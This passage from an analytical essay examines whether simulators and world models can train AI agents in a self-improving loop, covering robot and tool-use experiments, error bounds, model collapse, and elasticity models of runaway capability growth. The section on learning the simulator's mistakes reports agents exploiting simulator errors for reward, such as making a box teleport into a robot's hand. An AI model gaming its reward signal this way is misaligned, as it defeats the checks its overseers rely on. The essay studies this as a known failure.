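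Zhou and colleagues then trained one agent in the original model and one in the repaired model, and tested each 50 times in each of four real scenes. The agent trained in the repaired model succeeded in 76.5% of trials, compared with 46.0% for the other. Both faced the same object placements, and the operator didn't know which agent was running, so unconscious help from the operator can't explain the gap. The repair barely changed the simulator's realism, so the agent needed a simulator that predicted consequences correctly, and more lifelike video would not have fixed the problem. The comparison doesn't include the agent before training, so it doesn't show whether training in the original model helped at all.

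Other robot studies found an effect in the same direction. In *Do Robotic World Models Really Follow Actions?* (2026), agents on four real tasks had success rates 12 to 24 points higher after training with a world model that followed their actions more closely. Each success rate comes from only 25 trials, so a 12-point difference is three more successes. *WorldArena 2.0* (2026) trained agents in seven world models with three ways of calculating the reward. Every combination produced agents that outperformed the starting agent but did worse than agents trained in the benchmark's own simulator.

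### When a less faithful simulator teaches more

A simulator's value for training depends on more than how accurately it predicts consequences. Another *Qwen-AgentWorld* experiment trained agents to use software tools, such as databases and file systems, with the same world model under two sets of instructions. In one version, the world model only responded to the agents. In the other, it was also told to create difficulties, such as occasional errors, results spread over several pages and batch operations that failed halfway.

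Without these instructions, the agent's score on Tool Decathlon, a benchmark covering 32 applications, fell from 32.4 to 31.5. With them, it rose to 36.1. On MCPMark, which has 127 tasks, the score rose from 21.5 to 24.6 without the instructions and to 33.8 with them. Some skills didn't improve in either version. For example, the agent failed every task involving Playwright, a browser automation tool, before and after training.

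Besides adding difficulties, the instructions specified what final state counted as success and what format the world model's responses should have. They may therefore have helped partly by keeping the simulation coherent, and not only by exposing the agent to difficulties. The Qwen team thinks that the uninstructed world model had too little information to respond faithfully, and that simulated training in general depends on a detailed enough starting state. An experiment with the extra information but no added difficulties would separate the two explanations.

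For web search, the team had the world model simulate fictional worlds. Each of the 1,000 practice worlds was based on a database of a few hundred invented but consistent facts, such as a 2029 ranking of smartphones with real brands and imaginary models. A database query supplied the correct answer, and a language model wrote a question to match. Because the facts were invented, the agent couldn't answer from memory and had to learn to search. It was also unlikely to mistake these facts for real ones.

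The test was WideSearch, a set of 200 tasks in which an agent fills in a table with information from the real web. Its item F1 score measures how many cells are right and penalizes both missing and wrong entries. Training in invented worlds raised the 35B agent's score from 34.02 to 50.31, although the agent saw no real web pages during that training.

Training in simulation even worked better than training on the real web. Over the first 60 training steps, the agent in simulation reached 50.3, compared with 45.6 for an agent that used a live search engine. This may be because the agent in simulation learned to read more of the pages it found. Both agents cut their searches from about five per task to three and a half, but the agent in simulation went from opening 2.5 pages per task to 4, while the agent on the live web fell to 1.5. Real search results often show enough of the answer that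 opening the page seems unnecessary. The world model had instructions to show only part of the answer, so the agent learned to read further, which helps when a task requires a table with complete information.

So the simulator did better by being less like the web in one helpful respect. A benchmark that compares simulated outputs with real ones would penalise this difference, so it is an imperfect guide to how much an agent will learn. The invented questions have no answers on the real web, so the two agents must have practised on different questions, and some of the gap may come from the questions rather than the simulator. Sixty steps are also too few to show which agent would end up better.

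### Smaller gains for a stronger agent

The 397B agent gained much less from invented worlds than the 35B agent did. Its item F1 score rose 3.87 points, from 70.11 to 73.98, while the 35B agent's rose 16.29 points. An agent that already scores 70 has less room to improve, so a fairer measure is the share of the remaining distance to 100 that each agent covered. The 35B agent covered 25% and the 397B agent 13%.

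WideSearch also has a stricter score, which counts complete rows of the table. On that score, the small agent rose from 13.72 to 24.21, closing 12% of the gap to 100, and the large agent rose from 45.69 to 51.74, closing 11%. By this measure, the large agent benefited almost as much as the small one, so whether the returns to simulated practice were falling depends on which score is used.

The large agent had another disadvantage because the largest Qwen-AgentWorld model is no bigger than the agent itself. The small agent could learn from a simulator with about eleven times as many parameters as it had. In a loop where agents build their own simulators, every agent would learn from a simulator no bigger than itself, so the large agent's modest gains are probably a better estimate of the gains from such a loop.

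### Practice at predicting

More surprisingly, learning to predict an environment can also help a model act as an agent. *Qwen-AgentWorld* trained a 35B model only to predict what an environment would return after an action. During this training, the model made one prediction at a time, used no tools and completed no tasks. The researchers then tested it as an agent, with no further training.

| Benchmark | Type of work | Before | After |
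|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | Command line | 33.25 | 39.55 |
| SWE-Bench Verified | Software repair | 64.47 | 67.86 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | Harder software repair | 42.18 | 47.42 |
| WideSearch (item F1) | Web search | 33.38 | 46.17 |
| Claw-Eval | Office tasks | 53.60 | 64.88 |
| QwenClawBench | Office tasks | 39.76 | 49.43 |
| BFCL v4 | Calling functions | 62.29 | 71.25 |

The prediction training included no data from the kinds of environment in the last three rows. On WideSearch, prediction training alone produced more than three quarters of the gain that the same starting model got from practising searches in invented worlds.

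The likely reason is that choosing an action well requires some idea of what it will do. An agent that can predict a command's result can reject a bad command without running it. In one Terminal-Bench task, the agent has to set up a mailing list, but the mail server rejects messages to the list's address because it doesn't recognize the recipient. Before the training, the model assumed that telling the server where to deliver the messages would be enough, and it tried different delivery settings until it ran out of time. After the training, it correctly predicted that the server checks whether a recipient exists before looking up the delivery route. It added the list's addresses to the table of known recipients, and the setup passed every test.

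The researchers also looked for this pattern across the turns in which the model's written reasoning contained an explicit prediction. They compared each prediction with what the environment returned. The share of correct predictions rose from 69.9% to 78.3%.

This fits the explanation but doesn't prove it. The comparison model had no extra training, so part of the improvement could come from extra practice at careful reasoning of any kind. A model given the same amount of training on, for example, mathematics puzzles would be a useful control. The Qwen team cites two studies that offer some independent support. Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) trained agents to predict terminal output while they were learning to do tasks, and roughly doubled their scores on Terminal-Bench 2.0. Qian and colleagues (2026) found that agents make poor use of a world model when it is available only as a separate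 tool. Prediction seems to help most when it is part of the agent's own reasoning.

This matters for the feedback loop because a single model could be both simulator and agent. Training it to simulate better would then also make it a somewhat better agent, even without practice tasks.

### Learning Minecraft from recordings

*Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* (Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap, 2025) tested how far an agent could get toward finding a diamond in the video game Minecraft without playing the game during training. Finding one takes an experienced player about 20 minutes and 24,000 mouse and keyboard actions, because the player first has to make a series of increasingly good tools.

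Their agent, Dreamer 4, learns in three stages from 2,541 hours of recorded human play:

1. A network learns to predict the next images in the recordings from the previous images and the player's actions. This is the world model.
2. The same network learns to imitate the players and to predict when they will complete a task.
3. The agent practises in the world model. Each attempt starts from a moment in the recordings, and the world model generates what follows from the agent's own choices. The network's predictions of success supply the reward.

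The agent then played the real game for 1,000 one-hour episodes. It made an iron pickaxe, the last tool needed before diamonds, in 29% of them and found diamonds in 0.7%, or about seven episodes. An agent built on Gemma 3, a general vision-language model from Google, and trained to imitate the same recordings made the pickaxe in 11%.

Those two agents started from different networks, so simulated practice alone doesn't explain the gap between them. A better comparison is between Dreamer 4 after the second stage and after the third. Simulated practice made it faster and more successful, and Hafner and colleagues found that the advantage over imitation was largest for the hardest items. The world model had learned from the same recordings that the agent imitated, so the practice added skill without new data from the game. An agent can therefore learn more from a set of recordings by practising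 in a simulator built from them than by copying the people in them.

The experiment doesn't show whether a better world model would have trained a better agent. Hafner and colleagues compared world models by having a person play in them rather than by training an agent in each. The person completed 14 of 16 small tasks, such as building a wall or rowing a boat, in Dreamer 4's world model and only five in the best rival. The rival tended to add large structures that the player had never built, and an agent would presumably learn little about building in such a world. Even Dreamer 4's world model retains only the last 9.6 seconds, so it can lose what was behind the player, and the inventory sometimes changes by itself.

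### Does the agent's practice improve the simulator?

In most of the experiments so far, the simulator didn't change once the agent began practising in it. Agents sometimes supplied data beforehand. GroundedDream's world model, for example, learned partly from recordings of a robot agent's successes and failures. SIMA 2, which practises in Genie 3's generated worlds, is the best-known candidate for a loop in which practice also improves the simulator. According to Google DeepMind's technical report, Gemini scores a video of each attempt from 0 to 100, and 50 or more counts as success.

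The researchers first tried this in ASKA, a Viking survival game that the agent had not trained on. SIMA 2 initially succeeded at fewer than a quarter of a fixed set of tasks, such as gathering berries or putting out a campfire. After repeated training on its own attempts, it succeeded at all of them and scored higher on average than people with several hours' experience of the game. These scores come from the same model that supplied the reward, so the agent may partly have learned what that model scores highly. In a second, more convincing test, the agent practiced on tasks that Gemini chose and then followed people's instructions well enough to build a shelter within an hour, which requires real progress in the game.

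In Genie 3, the agent practised in generated city scenes, mainly on navigating to objects such as a lollipop in a candy store. Its scores rose on nearly all of these tasks, often by 25 points or more. They also rose on most of the tasks in natural landscapes, where it had not practised, so what it learned wasn't limited to the scenes it had seen. But Genie generated both sets of scenes and Gemini scored both, so the agent could have benefited from quirks that both sets shared. The experiment supports the claim that generated worlds can train agents, but it doesn't test whether better worlds train them better, because Google DeepMind did not train a second copy of the agent in worlds from a weaker generator.

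SIMA 2's earlier training in games left it about 8% below the original Gemini model on a coding benchmark, 15% below on mathematics and 20% below on science questions. Google DeepMind considers these losses modest, but they show that an agent can become more capable in its simulator and slightly less capable elsewhere. Qwen's prediction training, by contrast, improved results on all seven benchmarks.

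The technical report describes no update to Genie from any of this practice, so the agent learns from the simulator without improving it in return. *Quo Vadis, World Modeling?* (2026), a survey, has separate levels for using a world model to train an agent and for co-evolution. SIMA 2 and most of the other systems belong to the training level. Dreamer 4's world model stays fixed while the agent practises in it, and the Qwen team lists co-evolution as future work. Liu and colleagues, who also keep their world model fixed during practice, warn that as an agent improves, it may reach situations the model has never learned about, which would make the simulator less reliable.

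*WorldSample* (2026) comes closer to closing the other half of the loop. A robot practises on real objects, its attempts update the world model, and the world model generates more experience for the robot to learn from. The updates improved the match between predicted and real images from 8.5 to 28.4 decibels, roughly a hundredfold reduction in squared error. Across five tasks, the robot succeeded 82% of the time on average, compared with 56% for HIL-SERL, a method that learns from real attempts alone.

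Here the agent's practice clearly improves the simulator. But most of that improvement may come from having recordings of this robot and these objects, which an unskilled robot could also have supplied. For the loop to get stronger as it runs, a skilled robot's attempts would have to improve the world model more than the same number of attempts by an unskilled one.

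## What a simulator can and cannot teach about the real world

WorldSample's robot practised on real objects as well as simulated ones, so its world model received regular corrections. Most agents that train in simulators get no such corrections until they are used in the real world, and premise 3 requires that what they have learned still works there. A simulator can train them badly by making wrong predictions or by omitting a fact. Better modelling can reduce the wrong predictions, but a missing fact has to come from outside the simulator.

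### How small errors add up

Suppose an agent takes H steps and earns a reward between 0 and 1 at each step, so its total is at most H. The simulator's rewards are correct, but its probabilities for what happens next can be wrong. Let e be the total-variation error at each step, the largest difference between an event's probability in the simulator and its probability in reality. If e is 0.01 and an object slips 5% of the time in reality, it slips between 4% and 6% of the time in the simulator.

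In effect, each simulated step goes wrong with a probability of at most e. If the first step goes wrong, the agent has already earned its first reward, but the other H − 1 rewards could each be off by as much as 1. This changes the expected total by at most e(H − 1). A mistake at the second step can affect H − 2 rewards, and so on, down to a mistake that affects only the last reward. Adding these up gives

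e(H − 1) + e(H − 2) + … + e = e·H(H − 1)/2

If e is 0.01, the simulator's estimate of the total can be off by up to 12.25 out of 50 after 50 steps. After 200 steps it can be off by up to 199 out of 200, so almost any real result would be compatible with the estimate.

This sum overstates the problem because it keeps adding the chance of a first error even after the simulation has gone wrong. Lobel and Parr (2024) correct for this in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*. The chance that the simulation is still right after t steps is at least (1 − e)ᵗ, which lowers the limit to H − (1 − (1 − e)ᴴ)/e.

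| Steps (and highest possible total) | Simple limit on the error, e = 0.01 | Lobel and Parr's limit |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.45 | 0.44 |
| 50 | 12.25 | 10.5 |
| 200 | 199 | 113.4 |
| 1,000 | 4,995 | 900 |

No general limit can be lower than this one. Lobel and Parr prove this with an example equivalent to a robot that earns a reward of 1 for every step it stays upright. The robot never falls in the simulator, but in reality it has a 1% chance of falling at each step and can't get up again. Over 200 steps, the simulator predicts a total reward of 200, while the real average is 86.6.

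An agent that trains in the simulator can fall short of the best possible agent by up to twice the limit, because the simulator may underrate the best agent and overrate the one it trained. *Understanding Rollout Error in Graph World Models* (2026) finds that errors in scoring rewards grow in proportion to the number of steps, while errors in predicting what happens next can grow with the square of that number. Since the mathematics leaves little room for improvement, *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (2026) looks for progress in how researchers train simulators.

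Simulators also have to be more accurate to remain equally reliable on longer tasks. Under the simple formula, keeping the possible error below a tenth of the total requires e to be below about 0.4% for 50 steps and 0.02% for 1,000 steps. Developers can avoid some of this added accuracy requirement by keeping simulated attempts short and starting them from recorded moments, as Dreamer 4 does in Minecraft, but then the agent never practises a long task from beginning to end.

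These are worst cases. A simulator's overall accuracy can be a poor guide to whether an agent should rely on it. Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2026) prove in *Dual-Frontier* that even a tiny error can make the wrong action look best if two actions are almost equally good. They also prove that a simulator with the largest possible error can still predict every total correctly. For example, it might always get the wallpaper's colour wrong in a task where the wallpaper doesn't matter.

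Zhu and colleagues then measured what happens when an agent relies too much on a world model. A small language model, Llama-3.1-8B, chose a tool call, and Qwen-AgentWorld proposed a revision and predicted its consequences. On BFCL v4, the function-calling benchmark, Llama succeeded 69% of the time on its own but only 23% of the time when it always accepted the revision. On two other benchmarks, always accepting helped slightly. When Llama accepted a revision only if its predicted benefit was larger than the estimated error, its success rate rose to 78% on BFCL and to 98% or more on the other two. The same world model could therefore be harmful or very useful, depending on whether the agent had a good estimate of when the model was wrong.

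### Learning the simulator's mistakes

The formulas assume that the simulator's error is small everywhere. But a learned simulator is usually accurate only in situations similar to its data, and training can push an agent into other situations. Reinforcement learning strengthens whatever behaviour earns a high reward in the simulator. If the agent happens on a simulator error that raises its reward, it learns to repeat the behaviour that triggers the error. Researchers call this model exploitation.

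*Auditing a Learned Simulator for Legged Robots* (2026) describes an extreme case. The researchers rebuilt a simulator for ANYmal D, a four-legged robot, from 10,000 rows of recorded walking. It accurately predicted recordings it had not been trained on, but none of the recordings included a fall, so it couldn't learn to predict one. When agents trained in it, at most 0.2% of 512 simulated episodes ended in a fall. When physics determined the robot's motion instead of the learned simulator, the same agents fell in all 80 episodes.

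In the simulator, the agents met situations that were 6.6 to 7.9 times further from the recorded data than those met by an agent from the simulator's original developers. Only 12.8% of the speeds they practised were close to a speed in the recordings. Giving the simulator five prediction heads instead of one did not fix the problem. One of the resulting agents avoided falling by standing still instead of walking, and another fell every time.

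Exploitation of simulator errors can be easier to spot when the simulator produces video. In *Coupled Local and Global World Models for Efficient First Order RL* (2026), a humanoid robot was supposed to pick up a box. The agent learned to move the robot's hand into a lifting pose, which made the box teleport into the hand.

*PlayWorld* (2026) reports that agents in several training runs learned actions that made little sense in reality but earned high rewards in the world model, and that many of these agents still worked well on the real robot. An agent can learn a few unrealistic actions along with a sound way of grasping. The study also warns that such actions can build up during training, so the agent's scores in the simulator keep rising while its real success rate falls.

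One defence is to give simulated experience less weight in the agent's training when it seems unreliable. *HaWMPO* (2026) does this for the worst segments, using an added model that estimates how badly the world model is hallucinating. The defence works only to the extent that the added model detects the hallucinations.

Ordinary accuracy tests tend to miss exploitable mistakes because they check the simulator on actions that somebody has already taken. *World Models for Robotic Manipulation* (2026), a survey, therefore recommends testing simulators while an agent is trying to score highly in them, and checking that the simulators rank agents in the same order as real trials do. *WorldFailBench* (2026) tests whether world models reproduce the way a robot agent fails and the change in a scene at which it starts to fail. It found substantial gaps across seven world models. These gaps matter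 for training because an agent learns to avoid a failure only if it occurs in the simulator.

However, *Reinforcing Action Policies by Prophesying* (2025) introduced Prophet, a world model that generated realistic failures, such as an arm stopping short of its target, even though its developers had fine-tuned it only on successful demonstrations. It may have learned to generate these failures from other data it was trained on before the fine-tuning. Researchers later had to repair Prophet because it showed objects ending up in the wrong place, which shows that a failure can look realistic and still be the wrong result for the action the robot took.

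A more capable agent will probably find more of a simulator's mistakes, so simulators, like verifiers, may have to improve with each generation of agents.

### What a closed loop cannot find out

Suppose two kitchens look identical in every recording, but a drawer sticks in one of them and nobody opened it on camera. A simulator built from the recordings will be the same for both kitchens, and so will an agent that trains in it. If the agent has to predict whether the drawer will open, it will be wrong about one of the kitchens. Running the feedback loop for more rounds won't help, because every round depends on the same recordings.

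Information theory has a general form of this argument, called the data-processing inequality. Let W be some fact about the world. Let D be everything the loop has at the start, including data, rules and pretrained networks, and let S be anything it computes from D without further contact with the world. Then

I(W; S) ≤ I(W; D)

where I measures how much one thing reveals about another. Whatever the loop computes can't reveal more about the world than it already had.

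Zhu and colleagues also prove that when an agent relying on a world model does badly, even unlimited records of its behaviour may not show whether the agent or the model was at fault, because the answer can depend on an action nobody has tried. They built 400 pairs of small artificial worlds that differed only in the result of one untried action. Judgements based on the records alone were right 50.25% of the time, no better than chance. After the missing actions were tested, the judgements were right every time.

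A closed loop can learn important things despite the inequality. In the inequality's sense of information, a theorem adds nothing new for anybody who has the axioms, even if mathematicians take three centuries to prove it. The rules of chess fit on a page, yet AlphaZero, a program that learned only from those rules and from playing against itself, became much better than any person. In *Learning Through Simulation*, Aronowitz and Lombrozo (2020) similarly argue that simulation can be essential for people to learn from what they already know. How much a closed loop can learn therefore depends on how much follows from its data and rules.

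A closed loop can also teach an agent how to find things out. The agent in the kitchen can't learn in advance which drawer sticks. But if it practises in thousands of simulated kitchens where different drawers stick, it can learn to pull gently before pulling hard. That habit is useful in both real kitchens.

### Exact and approximate simulators

In some fields, the simulator contains all the rules that matter. Go is defined by its rules, so a program that applies them reproduces the game exactly, and no error accumulates over 50 steps or 5,000. Other simulators are exact about some things and approximate about others.

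| Field | What a simulator can get exactly right | What it has to estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Go | Legal moves and the winner | Nothing |
| Mathematical proof | Whether each step follows from the axioms | Whether the formal statement says what people meant |
| Software | What a program does when it runs | How users and outside services will respond |
| Robotics | The geometry of known parts | Friction, contact, and how soft objects bend |
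| Biology | Reactions that scientists have already measured | Everything else in the cell |
| Society | Formal rules, such as how to count votes | What people will do |

The results from *Qwen-AgentWorld* fit this division. Web search, which depends most on outside facts, was the hardest environment to simulate. All three judges scored factual accuracy lowest of the five criteria. It improved the most during reinforcement learning but remained the lowest.

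Simulations of society depend even more on outside facts. According to the podcast Latent Space, Simile built digital twins of 1,000 real people that reproduced their behaviour with 85% accuracy. The team draws on interviews, transactions and controlled trials, because text from the web captures what people say better than what they do. If mistakes spread from one simulated person to the next, 85% would be low for a long simulation in which each person reacts to the others.

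Developers can also combine exact and approximate parts. *Video Generation Meets Agent Harness* (Fan, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reviews designs in which a game engine or a program keeps track of the world and a video model only draws it. In such a design, a box couldn't teleport into a robot's hand unless the program moved it there. But a person or an agent still has to write the rules for how the box moves, and those rules are approximate for the same reasons as before.

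### Lee's objection and the replies

In Understanding AI's *Why I'm skeptical simulation can enable superintelligence*, the journalist Timothy B. Lee argues against simulation as a route to superintelligence because accurate simulation requires a lot of real-world data. He says simulation can't replace the slow work of gathering that data, which he calls "an essential precondition for creating a realistic simulation".

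The objection builds on a 2023 Understanding AI essay, *Why I'm not afraid of superintelligent AI taking over the world*. In chess, both players see the whole board and the rules never change, so more computing power makes a program stronger. Lee thinks most important tasks are not like this. For example, Thomas Edison tested 1,600 materials to find a good filament for the light bulb. Similarly, a physics student who has reached the frontier of the field after 20 textbooks won't gain a superhuman understanding of physics by reading 180 more.

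Lee put this to the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who replied that a more intelligent designer could avoid some of the trial and error. If a design depends on an unmeasured quantity, the designer can choose another design that works whatever that quantity is, much as Lego bricks fit together without measuring. This is a good reply where such designs exist, but it doesn't help Edison if every possible filament depends on how its material behaves when hot.

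Readers of Understanding AI argued about a harder case, the launch of a new rocket. One side said that no computer will ever simulate a launch atom by atom, so engineers have to simplify, and they need a physical test to find out whether they simplified correctly. They added that a supplier might deliver a part that doesn't match its specifications. The other side said that builders rely on past data, and a new skyscraper design usually stands the first time.

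The skyscraper example shows that a field can collect enough data to make most new tests unnecessary. But that data came from generations of measurements of steel, concrete and wind, which supports Lee's view of where the knowledge has to come from. Lee's objection is therefore strongest in new fields, which have little past data. In a mature field, an AI system might achieve a lot by making better use of existing measurements.

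Building a simulator can require a lot of real data. Qwen's world model used more than 10 million records of real interaction. Qwen also added specialist texts on law, medicine, finance and industrial control, because simulating a hospital's computer system, for instance, requires medical knowledge. All of this data was for simulating computers, which are much more predictable than cells or crowds.

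However, people did not have to supply most of these records by hand. The main scalable source was a system that invented tasks and ran agents on them around the clock, in working terminals and browsers and on virtual phones and desktops. For software, then, the feedback loop can include gathering real data.

Lee's critics have two further replies. First, the fields with exact simulators are wide and valuable. They include mathematics, much of software engineering, and part of AI research, since running an experiment's code gives its real result. A loop could still make progress in these fields without learning anything new about friction or proteins. Second, skills can transfer even from invented worlds. The Qwen team's search agents could use their skills on the real web because the invented one was similar enough. The world model got that similarity from real data, so transfer reduces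 the new data each skill requires but still depends on the original data.

### Model collapse

Some critics expect closed loops, in which each model learns only from the previous one's output, to lose information. This loss is called model collapse. Suppose a model estimates the average and spread of heights from 100 people, then generates 100 artificial heights for the next model to learn from, and so on. With a sample of 100, the standard maximum-likelihood estimate of the variance, which measures the spread, is on average 1% too small. After 100 generations, about 37% of the original variance remains on average. Very tall and very short people disappear from the data first.

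*AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov et al., 2024) reports a similar decline in language models. Each generation was trained on text written by the one before, and the text got worse. In *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, Gerstgrasser and colleagues (2024) replied that this decline depends on discarding the original data. When they kept that data and added each generation's output to it, the error stopped growing. Collapse is therefore avoidable, and the remaining dispute is mainly about how much real data a loop must keep and how carefully it must filter the generated data.

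Synthetic data can even improve training when it is tied to something real. A reader at Understanding AI gave the example of DALL-E 3, OpenAI's image generator, which worked much better when an AI system wrote 95% of its training captions. The pictures were still real, and the more detailed captions helped the model learn more from them. Someone replying in the same discussion agreed that synthetic data may help models absorb what is already in their training data, but argued that only contact with the outside world can add new knowledge.

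Training in a simulator also filters attempts, because the verifier rewards some and rejects others. If a coding agent learns only from programs that pass sound tests, its mistakes don't automatically become the next agent's training data. This works only if the verifier is right. When a world model generates the experience and a language model judges it, both can make the same mistake, and the loop can then reinforce it in every round.

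### Evidence from real robots

Robotics is the hardest common test of premise 3 because a robot has to handle the actual friction and weight of real objects. Results from 2025 and 2026 range from complete failure to strong transfer. The first group of ANYmal D agents fell in all 80 test episodes. The agent trained in the repaired version of Prophet still failed almost a quarter of its real-world attempts. GroundedDream's corrected world model helped its agent more in a simulated benchmark than on real tasks, but the two sets of tasks differed, so the sim-to-real gap may explain only part of the difference.

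The most optimistic report comes from a company, World Labs. Its *Building Worlds That Train Robots* (2026) says that robots learned complex manipulation tasks with no real-world training data and then worked reliably for hours. World Labs first records the real robot, its sensors, the surroundings, the objects and demonstrations of the task. It reconstructs these as a simulation and checks, for example, that the same sequence of arm movements packs a box the same way in the simulation as in reality. Then it creates thousands of variations with different lighting, clutter, physics and camera positions, and trains the robot's agent on them.

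So "no real-world training data" applies to the agent but not to the simulator, which starts from a detailed record of the real task. The variations do something similar to what Bostrom suggested. An agent that practises with many levels of friction can learn a grip that works at all of them, so nobody has to measure the friction of the actual box. This works only if the real friction lies within the range the developers chose.

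General-purpose models may offer another way to apply skills learned virtually to the physical world. Dong and colleagues note that in 2026 evaluations, two leading models, GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5, controlled robots directly without changes to their weights. These models are still worse at handling objects than at other work. It is also unclear whether their training included robot data, so the results may not be evidence of such transfer.

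When transfer fails, the robot can collect the data that the simulator lacks. In the teleporting-box study, researchers ran the exploiting agent on the real humanoid, where the trick didn't work, and recorded what happened. After each round, they trained the world model further on its original 16.5 hours of robot play and everything collected since. The corrected model stopped teleporting the box. The agent's exploitation led the researchers to the exact situations where the model was wrong, which random data collection might have taken much longer to find.

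Robots that are already at work could do this on a much larger scale. Sergey Levine, a robotics researcher, told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in 2025 that once robots are competent enough to be useful, they can collect experience on the job and improve from it. Levine thought this "flywheel" could start very soon, especially for robots with a narrow range of tasks.

The information argument no longer applies once fresh data enters the loop, because the loop is no longer closed. But the loop then depends on the speed of the real world, the inefficiency Hong warned about. It also needs more real tests as the remaining improvements get smaller. Zhu and colleagues show that the number of real tests needed to confirm that one way of acting is better than another grows with the inverse square of the difference between them, so confirming an advantage of one percentage point takes about a hundred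 times as many tests as confirming an advantage of ten. Reusing the same tests for many decisions greatly reduces the number needed. In one of their experiments with small artificial worlds, 664 real tests were enough for 200 decisions that would otherwise have taken 350,400.

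## When a loop converges and when it runs away

Fresh real-world data can keep a simulator accurate, but a loop with an accurate simulator may still stop producing improvements. Premise 4 requires that gains do not shrink from round to round. Researchers often call feedback loops "convergent", which can mean that the gains are shrinking towards zero or, loosely, that they are building towards a singularity.

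### Three meanings of "convergent"

In machine learning, training usually converges to a stable point, where more training changes almost nothing. Yampolskiy (2015), in *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software*, gives the example of a supercompiler, a program that rewrites other programs to make them faster. If it rewrites its own code, the first pass might improve it by 20% and the second by 3%, and after a few more passes there would be nothing left to change.

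Convergence can also mean that systems with different starting points end up alike, much as insects and mammals evolved eyes separately. Kumar, Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues (2026), in *Digital Red Queen*, found similar convergence in Core War, a game in which programs called warriors try to crash each other inside a shared virtual computer. A language model evolved a warrior to beat an initial one, then another to beat both, and so on. Over many rounds, warriors from separate runs behaved more and more alike. They also did better against human-designed warriors they hadn't faced before. This is good evidence of convergence, but only in one narrow game.

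In the technical sense, a loop converges when it settles at a stable point, which means its capability has a maximum. Saying that progress "converges on a singularity" almost reverses this meaning. In Solomonoff's speed explosion, the dates of the doublings converge on the end of the fourth year, but only because the speed grows without limit. A proof that the simulator loop settles would have to cover the whole loop, because training can settle within one round and then resume from a higher level in the next round's better simulator.

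Wen points out in a 2026 survey of self-improving AI that a loop can be stable and well grounded in outside evidence while it optimizes for a goal that is no longer worth pursuing. Noticing that the goal has lost its value requires a standard from outside the loop.

### A small model of the loop

Suppose that an agent with 1% more capability builds a simulator that is a% better, and that a 1% better simulator trains an agent with b% more capability. An extra 1% of capability before a round then becomes about a × b% after it. This product is the loop elasticity, e. If e is constant,

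log Cₙ₊₁ = c + e log Cₙ

where Cₙ is capability after n rounds and c determines how much a round achieves for an agent with a capability of 1. The table uses c = log 2 and a starting capability of 1, so the first round always doubles capability.

| Rounds | e = 0.4 | e = 0.9 | e = 1 | e = 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 2 | 2.6 | 3.7 | 4 | 4.6 |
| 3 | 2.9 | 6.5 | 8 | 12.5 |
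| 4 | 3.1 | 10.8 | 16 | 41.3 |
| 10 | 3.2 | 91 | 1,024 | 65 million |
| Ceiling | 3.2 | 1,024 | None | None |

When e is 0.4, the second round multiplies capability by 1.3 and the third by 1.1, and capability levels off near 3.2 times its starting level. Any loop with e below 1 levels off where log C = c/(1 − e). When e is 1, capability doubles every round. When e is 1.2, the multiplier grows each round, from 2 in the first to 3.3 in the fourth.

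Premise 4 is a stronger claim than premises 1 and 2, which require only that a and b be above zero. The experiments described so far give some support for premises 1 and 2. Premise 4 requires the product of a and b to reach 1. If both are 0.9, the product is 0.81 and the loop still levels off. A high value of one can make up for a low value of the other, since 1.5 × 0.8 is 1.2. None of those experiments measured a or b, so they don't show whether the product reaches 1.

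A loop that levels off can still produce large gains. With an elasticity of 0.9, just below 1, the ceiling is 1,024 times the starting capability. Such a loop is also hard to recognize early, because after four rounds the agent has reached 10.8 times its starting capability, compared with 16 times for a loop that never levels off.

The elasticity e also determines whether one system's lead over another shrinks or grows. In this model, systems that start out different end up alike if the loop converges. If e is 0.4, for example, a 1% lead shrinks to about 0.4% after one round and 0.16% after two. If the loop runs away, the systems move further apart. With e at 1.2, the same 1% lead grows to about 46% after twenty rounds.

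Multiplying a by b gives e only if the simulator is the only link between rounds, as when each round trains a new agent from scratch. If the agent keeps its earlier skills, those skills are a second link, and e is the sum of the two links' elasticities. For example, if the simulator contributes 0.4 and retained skill contributes 0.5, e is 0.9.

Elasticity also depends on the scale used to measure capability. On a scale that rises by one point each time capability doubles, the runaway loop in the last column scores 0, 1, 2.2, 3.6 and 5.4, and its elasticity is always below 1, although the loop itself hasn't changed. An elasticity therefore means little unless researchers also report the scale. A benchmark with a maximum score of 100 can't show runaway growth.

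### Why the elasticity can change

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, analyse AI research in a similar way. They multiply the elasticities along each feedback loop, then add the products for loops that run through the same variable. Their threshold is also 1, but it applies to the rate of improvement rather than the level of capability after a round. Below their threshold, growth slows but need not stop. For example, if the rate of improvement rises with the square root of capability, the elasticity is 0.5, and capability eventually grows with the square of time. An elasticity estimated for one model therefore can't simply be used in the other.

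Cunningham and colleagues stress that elasticities can change, so a period of acceleration may be temporary. Suppose two processes each use half of the computing in AI training, and AI can improve only one of them. If that process needed a tenth as much computing, the total would fall to 55% of what it was. If it needed none, the total would fall to 50%, so overall efficiency can at most double. The same limit would apply to a simulator loop if agents kept speeding up the simulator while tests on real robots took as long as before. There can also be a limit on how much a single process can improve. If code already uses half of a chip's capacity, better code can at most double its speed.

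*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (Burtsev, 2026) divides the strength of the feedback by the rate at which further progress gets harder, which gives a reproduction number like the one for an infectious disease. A small gain in capability leads to larger gains in later development cycles if this number is above 1, and its effect fades if the number is below 1.

The reproduction number applies near the current level of capability and does not imply endless growth. If progress under current methods has a limit, the number can fall as capability approaches it. For example, a number that starts at 2 falls to 1 halfway to the limit and to 0.4 at 80% of the way, if the feedback keeps the same strength while progress gets harder at the rate Burtsev uses for illustration. A scientific breakthrough could then raise the limit and restart the amplification.

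The pace of progress doesn't reliably show whether a loop has passed the threshold. Adding researchers and computing power can produce rapid progress even when the reproduction number is below 1, and a loop that has just passed 1 may look like ordinary progress at first. Burtsev also shows that laboratories can pass the threshold together when none would do so alone. If two laboratories each have a reproduction number of 0.7, and each also gains 0.4 from the other's improvements, their combined number is 1.1. Such improvements could spread through shared simulators.

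### Regret and the PAIRED guarantee

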